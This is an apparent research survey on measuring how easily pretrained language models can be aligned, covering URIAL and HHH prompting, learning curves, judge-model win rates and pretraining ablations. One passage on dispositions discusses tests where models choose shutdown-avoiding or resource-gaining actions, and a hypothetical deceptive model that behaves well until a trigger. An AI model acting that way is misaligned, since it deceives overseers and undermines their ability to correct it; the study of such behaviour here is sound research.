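# Outcome Measures for How Easily a Pretrained Language Model Can Be Aligned

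## What it means for a pretrained model to be easy to align

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training a large language model. A developer feeds the model web pages, books and code, and adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network) so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The result is a base model. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further until it responds to requests as an assistant would. Developers call this further training alignment, or post-training.

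Researchers disagree about how much alignment tuning a base model needs, partly because they use different measures. Five are common. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples before a question without changing the model's weights. A sample-efficiency curve plots the score after fine-tuning against the number of fine-tuning examples. Token-distribution shift is the difference between a model's next-token predictions before and after tuning. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a language model acting as judge prefers the tested model's answer to a reference answer. A rule-checked score is the share of answers that meet requirements a program can verify, such as a word limit.

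### From continuing text to answering

Suppose someone types "What should I check before buying a used bicycle?" into a base model. A likely continuation is: "How much should I pay? Is a shop safer than a private seller? We put these questions to three mechanics." That is how a magazine article might go on, and plenty of sentences like the first one open magazine articles. A tuned model might reply: "Look for cracks in the frame, then spin each wheel to see whether it runs straight." (Both replies are invented.)

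Models fresh from pretraining "complete text—they do not follow instructions", as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts it. According to Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, such a model responds to a question by repeating it, adding more questions, supplying surrounding context, or answering in a way people don't much like. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, warn against treating even an answer as an attempt to be right. A good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, and a model that continues such a page with a wrong answer has predicted the page well. A poor score from an unprompted base model therefore combines the effects of missing ability and of being trained to continue text rather than answer questions.

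Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. The developer collects prompts paired with desired responses and keeps training the model to predict the next token. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the change from pretraining lies in the data and in what counts as an error. A template marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and only the response contributes to the loss. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, the model minimises

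−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

Since the text after the assistant marker is always a good response, good responses become the likely continuation there.

Preference training instead uses examples that pair one prompt with a better and a worse response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the longer process used to build InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT. Hired labelers wrote demonstrations for SFT and then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. The language model then generated its own answers, and reinforcement learning made high-reward answers more likely. The reward can also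 come from a program that checks a maths solution. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. One variant went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

A pretrained model can also act as an assistant without changing its weights, through in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt and continues it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, treated prompting as a simple baseline for alignment. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), their prompt contained fourteen conversations in which the assistant behaves helpfully, followed by a user's request. Marks and colleagues point out that the model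 is still only predicting text; the prompt has made a helpful reply the most probable continuation. This method is called in-context alignment, and URIAL, the short prompt that Lin and colleagues designed, is the standard example.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A prompt containing fourteen conversations can produce a rudimentary assistant, which raises the question of what tuning adds. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to draw on when it talks to people. On this hypothesis, the base model can already write the good answer, as well as many other kinds of text, and tuning teaches it which kind to write.

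On its own that is hard to test, because nobody can look into a network and see where a capability came from. But Zhou and colleagues inferred that if alignment is mostly about style, one could "sufficiently tune a pretrained language model with a rather small set of examples". The number of examples needed could then serve as a measure of how easily a model can be aligned. Ouyang and colleagues had used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for the reward model, while Zhou and colleagues tried 1,000 examples and no preference stage.

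The number depends heavily on what "sufficiently" means. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objects that Zhou and colleagues never define the word, and that the corollary is much weaker if a model counts as sufficiently tuned when it responds safely 80% of the time. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) finds "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" similarly loose. Supporters take the hypothesis to mean that a little tuning achieves a lot, while critics take it to make the much stronger claim that scores should stop rising after a little tuning. Critics then show that scores keep rising, which can be true even if a little tuning achieves a lot.

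### A budget and a scorer

Any claim that a model is easy to align needs at least two quantities, the resources used to adapt it (the adaptation budget) and the quality of its answers afterward. The scorer that grades the answers may be a person, a judge model, a rule-checking program or an answer key. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the scorer in their definition of a task. A function S(x, y) grades an answer y to a prompt x, and the score is the average of S over prompts drawn from a stated distribution. The ease of aligning a base model is then measured by the smallest budget b at which this average reaches some target δ.

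Neither b nor δ has a natural value, so it is unclear whether 90% accuracy after 1,000 examples should count as "superficial". Vergara-Browne and colleagues study the whole trade-off instead of picking a threshold. This seems right, because the ranking of two base models can change with δ. One model may reach a passable score after fifty examples and then stop improving, while the other improves slowly at first but ends with a higher score.

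The effort allowed for alignment can also be measured in different units. Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort the evidence for the hypothesis into results about few training examples, few changed parameters, and prompts alone. There is no obvious way to convert between these. Fine-tuning is done once, for example, while a long prompt takes up space in every query. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose expressing all three in bits. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) suggests that one might hope a truly helpful model with no examples in its prompt would do as well as an unaligned model with a few, which would make tuning roughly equivalent to including those examples.

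The scorer matters just as much, because a small budget will look sufficient if the scorer rewards changes in style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that LIMA and the work that followed it mainly evaluated chatbot-style interaction, which needs "mostly cosmetic changes to a model's response style". A chat evaluation can't show whether the same budget would be enough for mathematics.

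The five measures differ in whether they specify a budget for adaptation or a way to score the result. Few-shot prompting and the sample-efficiency curve specify a budget and need a separate scorer. Win rates and rule-checked scores are scorers, and they measure ease only when the experimenter also reports the resources used for adaptation. Token-distribution shift takes both the standard and the budget from an existing tuned model. The tuned model writes a response, and the researcher checks how probable each of its tokens was under the base model. The tuned model is therefore the standard, and the budget is whatever its developer used to tune it. Researchers cannot compute the shift for a base model that has no tuned version.

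### Three things people mean by "aligned"

Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They adopt Askell and colleagues' goal that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, though a model can have some of these properties without the others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adopts the same definition as a pragmatic one and acknowledges that its techniques address honesty only superficially. Ouyang and colleagues add that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and they make no claim about "human values" in general.

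If a user asks for a three-sentence summary of a contract, all in lower case, a model that returns three lower-case sentences has followed the instruction in the right format. A model that opens with "Great question! Here's a summary" and writes eight sentences sounds like an assistant but has failed the request. A model could also sound like an assistant and follow the instruction, yet leave out the clause that hurts the user. This last failure concerns the model's dispositions, meaning whether it behaves honestly and safely, especially under pressure to do otherwise.

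Dispositions require a different kind of test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give a model a scenario and two possible actions. One action is misaligned but useful for something such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, and they count how often the model picks it. They use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt assigns it a particular role.

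*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* argues that a small amount of fine-tuning can fix a model's tone but not its dispositions. Internet text contains deceptive characters too, and a small set of helpful replies fits an honest assistant and a deceiver who is waiting for a trigger equally well. Marks and colleagues give some reason to doubt this conclusion. On their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, so good examples should make every bad character who would have answered differently less likely. But the deceiver who is waiting for a trigger would have given the same answers as the honest assistant, so the examples have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two and don't change their odds from pretraining. How much this matters depends on how common such deceivers are in the model's alignment prior, which neither a format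 check nor a chat win rate measures.

| Measure | Adaptation budget | What does the grading | Which sense of "aligned" it can register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Examples or tokens in the prompt | Any scorer | Whichever the scorer registers; the examples also supply format and tone for copying |
| Sample-efficiency curve | Number of fine-tuning examples | Any scorer | Whichever the scorer registers |
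| Token-distribution shift | Whatever tuning the reference model received | The tuned model's own choice of tokens | Mainly assistant tone, including stock refusals; dispositions only where they change the wording |
| Win rate | None until the experimenter states it | A judge model, with a reference answer | Tone and instruction following, mixed in one number; dispositions only if the prompts provoke them and the judge can detect them |
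| Rule-checked score | None until the experimenter states it | A program | Instruction following, for checkable requirements only |

Vergara-Browne and colleagues sensibly write "adapted" where others write "aligned", so that readers don't mistake their claims for claims about AI safety. Most evidence that alignment is easy concerns adaptation in this sense.

### What a low cost can be evidence of

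Alignment may not be superficial even if a base model becomes a decent assistant after a few hundred examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) criticizes the inference that alignment is superficial because superficial methods can achieve it. Such a method may reach a similar score in a different way, or only on the prompts in the test.

The other problem is that the pretraining corpus may already contain assistant-style data, meaning text in which a request is followed by a helpful reply. The hypothesis is that pretraining on broad, general text makes a model easy to align. But a model pretrained on assistant-style data has already learned from examples of assistant behavior, and these are left out when the fine-tuning examples are counted.

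Olmo 3 is a well-documented case because its developers publish their data. Its base model goes through midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture of about 100 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues report that 5.0% of the mixture comes from Flan, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, and 1.1% from the SFT data of an earlier assistant, Tülu 3. Together, these sources contribute roughly 16 million instruction documents. About another 8% of the mixture consists of step-by-step reasoning traces. The developers say they included this data to lay the groundwork for post-training. They also removed the chat markers from the Tülu data and joined the messages with blank lines, so a search for chat markup would miss them.

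The result is still a base model by the usual definition, because it has had no post-training. But fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples adds only one example for every 16,000 or so instruction documents it has already processed. This is a serious problem for claims about what pretraining does in general, though not for a developer who just wants a cheap assistant. The problem is relevant to existing research, because Olmo 3 is one of the models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use to measure how hard adaptation is.

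Most base models come with far less documentation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on the outputs of other language models "cannot be excluded" for recent models such as Llama or Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean. *Base LLMs refuse too*, another forum post, observes that the training data of the first LLaMA 7B predate November 2022 and so cannot include anything from ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues tuned a larger model of that generation, so this objection probably applies less to their original evidence than to later repetitions on newer models.

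A date cutoff removes chatbot transcripts but leaves the requests with helpful replies that ordinary web text has contained for decades. Zhou and colleagues took many of their training examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from wikiHow, because answers there already resemble a helpful assistant's. A corpus with no assistant-style data may not exist outside an experiment, so it is more realistic to ask how much difference a given amount makes.

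A controlled pretraining ablation can answer this. It pretrains matched models, called arms, that differ in only one part of the training data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple version. Two runs branch from the same checkpoint and continue for 50,000 steps each, one on natural text and the other on the same mixture plus 7% instruction data. Since both runs have the same length, the instruction data presumably displace some natural text, so a difference between the arms could come from having less natural text as well as from the added instruction data. *FineInstructions* (2026) controls for more. Its pipeline turns each source document into instruction-and-answer pairs and caps their total length at the length of the document, so the arms match in source material and nearly in token count but differ in the form of the text. Tice and colleagues apply the same approach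 to dispositions, varying only what the corpus contains about AI systems.

Such an ablation can test ease of alignment if the researcher gives every arm the same adaptation budgets and grades the answers with the same scorer. If the arm without added instruction data needs 2,000 examples to reach a score that the other arm reaches with 200, most of the apparent ease came from the instruction data. If the two arms score the same at every budget, the added data made no difference that this scorer could detect, and any apparent ease came from what the arms share, including old forum answers.

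## Prompting a base model with a few examples and no tuning

A prompt is the smallest amount of adaptation in common use. Any assistant behaviour then comes from both pretraining and the prompt, and the main difficulty with this measure is separating their effects.

### Fourteen conversations before ChatGPT

Askell and colleagues published their 4,600-word prompt in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. The full text is on GitHub in jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It opens with a paragraph describing an AI assistant that is helpful, polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable". Sample conversations follow, nearly all several turns long. In one, a person asks whether salt matters when making spaghetti, and the assistant first checks that they mean salt in the water. In another, the assistant gives a tentative answer about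 the result of a 1996 election in Bangladesh and asks the person to double-check it. Two of the researchers wrote these conversations ad hoc, before the team had built any of its tests.

The team tried the prompt on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For the main test, they wrote about 200 comparisons, each with a better and a worse response to the same query. They scored each response a to a query q by log [P(a|q) / P(a)], which measures how much more probable the query makes the response. A model passed an item if the better response scored higher. The prompt raised accuracy, especially in larger models. Accuracy also rose on the harmlessness items, although no sample conversation shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The test doesn't require the model to write anything, so a model can pass an item and still be unlikely to produce the better response.

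Contractors also chatted with pairs of models and picked the more helpful and honest reply about 6,000 times. They preferred replies from the model with the full prompt to replies from one with a short prompt containing a single conversation. Askell and colleagues did not include an unprompted model in this experiment because they expected it to lose the dialogue format and miss the end of its turn. The human comparisons therefore measure the effect of adding thirteen conversations to the first, but not the effect of the first conversation itself.

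These models were trained before ChatGPT was released, so their pretraining data can't have included its transcripts, and a base model can therefore become a rudimentary assistant without them. But the data did include plenty of text in which people help each other. Of the 400 billion pretraining tokens, 220 billion came from filtered web pages, 128 billion from books and about 40 billion from Python code. The remaining 12 billion or so came from smaller sources, including Stack Exchange, movie scripts and chat logs from a channel about the Ubuntu operating system. Nobody repeated the experiment without the Stack Exchange answers, so the result is weak evidence on whether assistant-style data in the broad sense is necessary.

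Askell and colleagues have a good illustration of why a prompt can achieve so much with so little text. Take the list of numbers from 1 to 63. If the list is in the prompt, the model predicts 64 next. If the researcher fine-tunes on the list instead, the model does not expect 64 at the start of a new document, though it will pick up the counting pattern once someone begins it. A prompt conditions the model on one particular document, whereas fine-tuning shifts its expectations about text in general. The researchers also found a way to move the prompt's effect into the weights, which they call context distillation. With C for the prompt, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the new one, they minimised

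D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's predictions without the prompt differ from the original's predictions with it. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

### URIAL step by step

URIAL, the prompt that Lin and colleagues published in 2023, is much shorter, at 1,011 tokens. It begins with a preamble adapted from the instructions for Llama-2-chat, the tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. Under the preamble, user queries and assistant answers will appear under separate headings, answers should be helpful, honest, well structured and engaging, and the assistant may decline controversial topics.

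The prompt next gives three worked examples, which are the same for every query. In the first, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests talking to someone. In the second, a user asks for help playing a detective who must get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. In the third, a user asks for common types of renewable energy. The real query then appears under its own heading, and the model continues from the answer heading. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

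Lin and colleagues restyled their example answers to be more structured and polite. They had noticed that people often disliked plain answers even when the facts were right, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote in this style. A plain answer to the energy question would be "Solar energy, wind energy" and so on. The URIAL answer opens with a greeting, gives a numbered list with a topic and details for each item, and ends with an invitation to ask more questions.

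For the test they collected 1,000 instructions from existing datasets, 800 of them ordinary requests and 200 meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 graded the ordinary answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the others on safety. The scores for Llama-2-7B show how much each kind of prompt contributed:

| Llama-2-7B with | Average of six aspects | Helpfulness | Safety | Words per answer |
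|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only, no examples | 2.90 | 3.05 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Plain examples | 3.18 | 3.32 | 1.97 | 87 |
| Examples retrieved to match each query | 3.72 | 3.98 | 2.17 | 157 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.33 | 4.22 | 4.29 | 200 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.37 | 4.08 | 4.97 | 179 |
| Developer's tuning (Llama-2-7B-chat) | 4.47 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 247 |

URIAL's three fixed examples, on unrelated topics, scored higher than examples retrieved from a pool of 800,000 instruction-and-response pairs. Lin and colleagues conclude that style matters more than relevance. But some of the difference comes from the refusal among URIAL's examples. Safety makes up a sixth of the average, and the safety score alone accounts for more than half of URIAL's lead over retrieval. With eight examples, the average rises only because of safety, and the other five aspects all get slightly worse.

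Stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned model, and Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 against 4.67. Mistral-7B scored 4.64 with three different examples, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the particular examples, though this was only one swap on one model. Lin and colleagues recommend URIAL as a measure, since a researcher could use the same fixed prompt to compare base models, or to follow one model through pretraining, without the differences that each developer's tuning introduces. They don't recommend it as a general replacement for tuning, which they expect coding, mathematics and agent tasks will still need.

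### The same prompt on more models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran that comparison on nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. Only 8% of the original URIAL test came from MT-Bench.

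| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned version | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
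| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scores higher on the first turn for two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It never scores higher on the second turn. The average gap is about 0.8 points on the first turn and 2.0 on the second.

Averaged over both turns, Llama-2-70B with URIAL (7.11) scores higher than Llama-3-70B (6.40) and the GPT-4 base model (6.50), even though the tuned versions rank the other way round. Almost nobody would call Llama 2 the best base model of the three. The models rank in the expected order on the first turn, so the reversal comes entirely from the follow-up questions.

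The gap between the URIAL score and the tuned model's score is no better as a measure of the base model, because a wider gap may only mean that the developer got better at tuning. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B, the tuned model's average rose from 6.85 to 7.64 while the URIAL score fell from 6.67 to 6.27.

Zhao and colleagues suspected that second turns went badly because every URIAL example stops after one exchange. They had GPT-4o write follow-up questions and answers to extend the examples to two turns. Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral-7B-v0.2's rose only from 5.55 to 5.68. The best variant kept the original single-turn examples and added three two-turn ones, with a line separating the two sets. It scored 6.71 with Llama and 6.31 with Mistral, still about a point below their tuned versions. A large part of Llama's second-turn weakness came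 from the prompt, so tests of conversation should include conversational examples. Lin and colleagues had supported their claim that URIAL handles several turns with only a case study.

The newest base model in the table dates from 2024. A developer who mixes instruction data into midtraining, as the Olmo 3 team did, may produce a base model that needs the examples much less, and the scores above don't show how such a model would perform.

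### Decoding, templates and stop rules

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the procedure always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). Top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The URIAL code uses temperature 0, top-p 1 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. Zhao and colleagues point out that the original URIAL paper never discusses the effect of these settings.

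The effect was large. With those settings and no examples, the Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first-turn MT-Bench questions, against 7.00 with URIAL. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 without examples and 6.95 with them. Temperature affected the base model most when it had no examples. With URIAL, nearly all settings gave similar scores, except for unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, and the tuned model scored about the same at every setting. Zhao and colleagues infer that fine-tuning, among other things, reshapes the probabilities so that even random sampling yields good text. A base model may give a sensible reply the highest probability but still give so much probability to everything else that sampling soon departs from that reply.

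Results on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, suggest that base models still need some adaptation. In this benchmark, a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo, and the win rate is adjusted for length. With no examples, the two base models won about 3% of these comparisons. Adding a single random example from SkillMix, a dataset of demanding requests with answers written by GPT-4-Turbo, raised this to 12% for Mistral and 9% for Llama. The bare model looks nearly as good as URIAL when a judge grades its answers alone, but much worse when the judge sees them next to a strong model's. Lin and colleagues also used greedy decoding, and without examples even Llama-2-70B scored poorly in their tests, at 3.33 out of 5. The claim that decoding alone is enough therefore holds for some base models on one benchmark.

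A base model often continues past the assistant's reply and writes the user's next message, which can distort the measurement. In a test of toxic language, Askell and colleagues found that their models added lines in which the user thanked the assistant and said the result looked great. These lines lowered the measured toxicity by more than the alignment prompt did, so the team blocked the tokens that open a new turn. An invented exchange after the real answer could also skew a judge model's score. To address this, evaluators can cut every output at the first sign of a new user turn, apply the same rule to every model, and report how many outputs ran on to the length limit.

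Templates cause similar problems. Askell and colleagues found that formatting changed the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by much more than their prompt did. Lin and colleagues chose their Markdown headings because those headings performed best. The name URIAL also refers to more than one prompt. The version that Zhao and colleagues print keeps the renewable energy question but replaces the other two examples with an arithmetic problem and instructions for deep-frying a turkey. Researchers who report a URIAL score should also print the whole prompt and the decoding settings.

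### How much of the answer is in the prompt

A URIAL prompt contains three polished answers in ChatGPT's style, so the experimenter may attribute to pretraining something the model copied from the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues tested what the examples contribute by taking them apart. These are the first-turn MT-Bench scores with the three URIAL examples:

| What the prompt contains | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
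|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to unrelated kinds of question | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Giving the model answers without questions provides almost the full benefit of correct question-answer pairs. These prompts show only what an answer looks like, which was nearly all these two models needed. But pairing answers with the wrong questions lowers scores substantially, which means the models also pick up whether the answers fit the questions. The pairing mattered more with six examples. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 7.81 with correct pairs, 6.98 with answers alone and 2.13 with each answer moved to the wrong question.

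The preamble made no significant difference. Zhao and colleagues tried every subset of the three examples with and without it, and first-turn scores rose with the number of examples either way. Small differences in these scores mean little, because the same Mistral model without examples scored 6.61 in one part of the study and 6.52 in another. The researchers attribute such fluctuations to the judge.

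Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, prompted base models with in-context examples and coarse hints about what the response should contain. The base models' responses were as similar to those of tuned models as the tuned models' responses were to each other. Lake and colleagues take this as further evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since it suggests that tuning captures useful behaviour the base model already has and doesn't extend it.

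The result is good evidence that the base model can write such a response, but weaker evidence that getting one takes little work. Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and the hint mentions blotting, cold water and salt. Deciding what to recommend was a large part of the task, and whoever wrote the hint has already done it. An experimenter who uses hints to measure ease of alignment should count them in the adaptation budget and report a score without them.

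Experimenters can check the effect of style by running plain and polished versions of the same examples. If a base model does well only with the polished ones, its score depends on text that the experimenter supplied. Grading the same outputs with an answer key or a rule-checking program also helps, because a greeting doesn't raise the score under either method.

### More examples and better examples

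Zhao and colleagues tested whether using more than three examples would close the remaining gap. They put up to 50 SkillMix examples in the prompt of Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 in that of Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer inputs. First-turn scores rose, then levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, and Llama's fell slightly beyond 100. Second-turn scores fell with more examples, eventually below the score with no prompt. Other researchers had found that translation, summarisation and classification keep improving with many examples, so assistant behaviour seems to be different. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that a model can infer the style of response from a prompt but gets too weak a signal to learn much else.

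Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding more. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth URIAL example and kept the one with the highest MT-Bench score. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more rounds raised it to 7.81, close to the tuned version's 8.27. However, the search used MT-Bench itself, and the gains carried over unevenly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the first added example raised the Llama model's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%. Examples chosen for Mistral also gave mixed results on two other base models, and Mixtral-8x22B did worse with one of the resulting prompts than with plain URIAL.

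This measure is appealing because it needs so few resources, but selecting the four-example prompt took 100 benchmark runs. The selection also makes comparisons between base models unfair if the prompt suits one of them better than the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that URIAL may do badly on recent models partly because its examples were chosen before those models were available.

The same examples can be used in a prompt or for fine-tuning. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning gave nearly identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored higher between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. Fine-tuning on single-turn examples improved second-turn answers to follow-up questions, while putting the same examples in a prompt made them worse. The counting illustration from Askell and colleagues may explain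 this difference. After a prompt made of fifty one-turn exchanges, the most natural continuation is another one-turn exchange. Fine-tuning changes the model's predictions for text in general, so the model is less tied to the layout of one document.

Few-shot scores also depend on how well a model uses a long prompt, which is separate from how easy it is to align. When Askell and colleagues put their prompt in front of programming problems, the smaller models wrote worse code than without it, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models wrote better code. A small model may score badly with a prompt of fourteen conversations because it handles long prompts poorly, yet still respond well to a little fine-tuning. Testing each model on a few-shot task with no assistant style in it, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative, can help separate the two. If a model also does badly on that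 task, its low assistant score probably has more to do with weak in-context learning than with being hard to align.

### A protocol for comparing two arms

Suppose a researcher has pretrained two matched models, one with added instruction data and one without, and wants to know which is easier to align by prompting. Testing both with several prompts, all written before anyone has seen a score, is fairer than comparing their average scores with URIAL alone. Five sets of examples would be a reasonable number, covering different topics and including some plain answers, some polished answers and some two-turn conversations. Both models get the same prompts, headings and stop rule. If the researcher searches for better examples, each model gets its own search with the same number of trials, on questions kept apart from the final test.

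The researcher also chooses decoding settings separately for each arm, trying the same small grid of temperatures, top-p values and repetition penalties on both, again on separate questions, and keeping the best for each. Otherwise arm A may score lower only because its probabilities are more spread out. The results should also include each arm's scores at one common default setting, since an arm that works without adjustment is easier to use.

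Then the researcher varies the number of examples k, starting from zero. Zero means the headings and the request with nothing else. Let S_A(k, p) be arm A's average score with k examples drawn from prompt set p, using its own best decoding, and define S_B(k, p) in the same way. The quantity of interest is

G(k) = average over p of [ S_B(k, p) − S_A(k, p) ].

The spread over p should accompany it, and first and second turns should have separate values.

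If G(0) is large and G(3) is close to zero, the instruction data has made arm B answer by default, and a short prompt can do the same for arm A. The added data then saves about the length of a URIAL prompt per query. If G(k) stays large at ten or thirty examples, the added data has taught arm B something that these examples do not supply. That could be assistant behaviour or better use of examples, and the review-labelling task would help to detect the latter.

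G(k) can also be negative. When Zhao and colleagues gave the URIAL prompt to the tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.2, its first-turn score fell from 7.92 to 7.58. The prompt may also lower the score of an arm with enough instruction data in its pretraining, and a researcher who tested only with three examples would then rank that arm as the harder of the two to align.

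## Fine-tuning on small sets and reading the learning curve

Unlike prompting, supervised fine-tuning changes a base model's weights. A sample-efficiency curve plots the model's score against the number of training examples. Researchers can use this curve to measure how easily a model can be aligned, but there are several ways to read it, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two models.

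### Making the curve

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 prompts with good responses. The researcher shuffles them, then tunes one copy of the base model on the first 10, another copy on the first 100, another on the first 1,000 and a last one on all of them. Each set contains the smaller ones, so moving along the curve only adds examples. The researcher then reshuffles and repeats the procedure, perhaps five times, because ten examples drawn at random can be unusually good or bad.

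The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, needs tuning at every training-set size. With 32 examples per update and three passes through the data, the model gets about nine updates from 100 examples and about 940 from 10,000. A rate that suits 940 updates may barely change the model in nine, and the low score would then reflect the rate more than the examples. The researcher can choose the rate and the number of passes on a separate development set, but should report that set's size, because a 100-example result is less impressive if it also took 500 graded development prompts. As with prompts, each arm should get its own search of equal size.

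The test prompts, decoding settings and grader stay the same for every point on the curve. Loss on held-out responses takes little compute to measure, but Zhou and colleagues found it misleading when they tuned LIMA. As training continued, the model's loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, while ChatGPT gave higher grades to the answers the model wrote. The team picked a checkpoint by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts.

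Researchers usually do only part of this. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a validation set to choose the number of training passes and averaged five runs, but did not vary the size of the main dataset. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tried up to six dataset sizes but used the same training settings for every model in a family. Learning curves can also be compared across stages of pretraining. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes tuning many intermediate checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on sampled subsets of the data, which gives a curve for each checkpoint.

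### Three readings that can disagree

Let S(n) be the average score over shuffles after tuning on n examples. One reading is the number of examples needed to reach a threshold δ:

n_δ = the smallest n for which S(n) ≥ δ.

Another is the area under the curve, which averages the score over all the sizes tried. Since researchers usually space the sizes by factors, they normally compute it on a logarithmic axis:

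A = [1 / (log n_max − log n_min)] ∫ S(n) d(log n), from n_min to n_max.

The third is the final level, S(n_max), which is the score with the largest training set.

Here is an invented example with two matched models. Arm B's pretraining included instruction data and arm A's did not.

| Fine-tuning examples | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 60% |
| 100 | 52% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 76% |
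| 10,000 | 80% | 80% |

With the threshold at 70%, arm B needs 100 examples and arm A needs 1,000, so arm B looks ten times easier to align. Both arms reach the same final level. The area under the learning curve, computed with straight lines between the points, is 72% for arm B and 59% for arm A.

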